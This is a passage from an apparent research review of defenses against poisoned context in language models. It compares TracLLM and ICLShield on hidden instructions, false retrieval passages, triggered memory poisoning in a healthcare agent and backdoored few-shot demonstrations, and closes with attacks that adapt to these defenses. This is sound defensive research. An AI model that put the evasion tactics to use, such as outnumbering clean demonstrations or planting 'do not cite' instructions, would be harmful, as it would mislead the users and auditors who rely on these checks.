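2. Score each group by its effect on the probability of the output.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and split each of them in half.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each remaining group is a single text.

TracLLM scores the groups alone, by leave-one-out and by Shapley value, then uses the highest score for each text. For the Shapley score, it averages only the largest 20% of the marginal contributions. In the example with two poisoned demonstrations, this would usually raise each one's score from 0.35 to 0.65. DemoShapley's threshold accidentally inflates scores in a similar way, but giving each poisoned text nearly full credit is an advantage when the goal is to find them all.

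The two main tests put five malicious texts in the context of Llama 3.1 8B. The texts were instructions hidden in long documents in one test and false passages in search results in the other. Precision is the share of returned texts that were malicious.

| Method | Precision, hidden instructions | Seconds | Precision, false passages | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
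| Shapley (5 or 10 permutations) | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| Each text alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

Leave-one-out did badly because any one of the five texts could produce the attacker's answer on its own. For the same reason, scoring each text alone did almost as well as TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time. TracLLM did much better when the attack needed two texts together. With GPT-4o-mini, it found 95% of the hidden instructions and 91% of the false passages in these attacks, while scoring each text alone found 14% and 36%.

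One experiment, on a healthcare agent, comes close to testing triggered poison in demonstrations. Before deciding what to do, the agent put 50 earlier "experiences" from its memory into the context. Three of them were malicious and contained a trigger. Across five ways of choosing the trigger, TracLLM found 98–100% of the malicious experiences. Removing the five texts that TracLLM returned cut the attack success rate from 74–93% to 0–7%.

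This is encouraging, because a record of an earlier case can serve much the same purpose as a demonstration. But the experiment didn't use an ordinary few-shot prompt of inputs and labels, and the label-detection tests in *DETAIL* and by Xie and colleagues, which did, had no triggers. So none of these studies tested an attribution method on poisoned demonstrations with triggers in a standard few-shot classification prompt.

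Such a prompt could be harder to check than a long document, where the attacker's false answer may appear only in the malicious texts. In a film-review prompt, the attacker's answer might be "Positive", which is also the label of many harmless demonstrations. These can make "Positive" more likely through majority-label bias, so they would also get positive scores. A poisoned demonstration with an effect of 0.70 would still stand out, but one with a weaker effect might not.

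TracLLM also can't detect whether an attack has taken place, because it always returns K texts, even if all of them are harmless. When there were three malicious experiences and K was five, at least two of the removed texts had to be harmless. Someone has to notice the wrong answer first and then inspect the texts that TracLLM returns.

### Adding clean demonstrations

ICLShield takes a different approach. It leaves the poisoned demonstrations in the prompt and adds clean ones to weaken their effect. Ren and colleagues explain it with a model of in-context learning in which the demonstrations provide evidence for two concepts, the real task and the attack. If R is the odds of the task concept against the attack concept, then under their assumptions

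probability that the attack succeeds ≤ 1/(R + 1).

Each clean demonstration multiplies R by how much better it fits the task than it fits the attack. If R starts at 1/9, the attack can succeed up to 90% of the time. Six clean demonstrations that each multiply R by 1.5 raise it to about 1.27 and lower that limit to 44%.

ICLShield chooses half of the new demonstrations for their similarity to the suspicious prompt, in the hope that they resemble the trigger, and half because the model is most confident of their correct labels. These are some of the results on film reviews:

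| Model | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy on ordinary reviews, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 71.7% → 19.6% | 89.8% → 83.1% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 99.5% → 38.4% | 90.0% → 85.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.6% → 17.2% | 94.7% → 94.4% |
| OPT 66B | 100% → 76.4% | 87.6% → 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 7.2% → 3.9% | 98.4% → 98.3% |

In the main comparison, ICLShield lowered attack success by 29 percentage points on average. Two older defenses, which try to remove the trigger by deleting odd words or translating the text into another language and back, lowered it by only about 3 points each. But ICLShield failed on OPT 66B, where the attack still worked three-quarters of the time and ordinary accuracy fell by 19 points. It also lowered GPT-NeoX's accuracy on news topics from 69.1% to 51.9%. The GPT-4o result is weak evidence for or against the defense, because the attack hardly worked on that model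 even without a defense.

Choosing demonstrations carefully seems to matter less than having clean ones at all. On GPT-Neo 1.3B, ICLShield cut attack success from 92.2% to 36.0%, and with randomly chosen clean demonstrations it was only about 9 points higher.

ICLShield also needs trusted, labeled examples. A user who has such examples could replace the suspicious demonstrations with them and remove the poison completely. ICLShield makes more sense when a user can add to a prompt but can't edit it, as with some shared templates. It doesn't score the existing demonstrations, so the user never learns which ones were poisoned.

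### Attackers who know the defense

A defense that stops existing attacks may fail against an attacker who plans for it. The two attacks in the main ICLShield experiments were published before ICLShield, and Jhuma and Faisal's random edits were not designed to avoid their filter. An attacker who knew about ICLShield could, for example, add more poisoned demonstrations to outweigh the clean ones.

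Wang and colleagues tested one attack of this kind, not on TracLLM but on an alternative method that asks GPT-4o which texts led to the answer. That method found 88% of the false passages in one dataset, but only 50% when each passage also contained an instruction not to cite it. Methods that delete texts and measure the result are harder to mislead this way because they don't rely on the model's own account.

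Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM against 13 existing attacks and gave a mathematical argument that it is difficult to evade. They prove that TracLLM with exact Shapley values finds all the responsible texts if there are at most K and either any one of them is enough to produce the output or all of them are necessary. An attacker could get around this limit by adding more than K texts, so the researchers also tried ten hidden instructions with K still at five. They removed the texts that TracLLM found and ran it again until the output changed. This took about two runs on average and lowered the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%.

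The proof also assumes that the other texts have no effect on whether the model gives that output. This is a reasonable approximation for a long document with a few planted sentences, but less so for demonstrations, which are in the prompt because they affect the answer. An attacker could exploit this by choosing a target label that many clean demonstrations already have, making the poisoned ones harder to tell apart.
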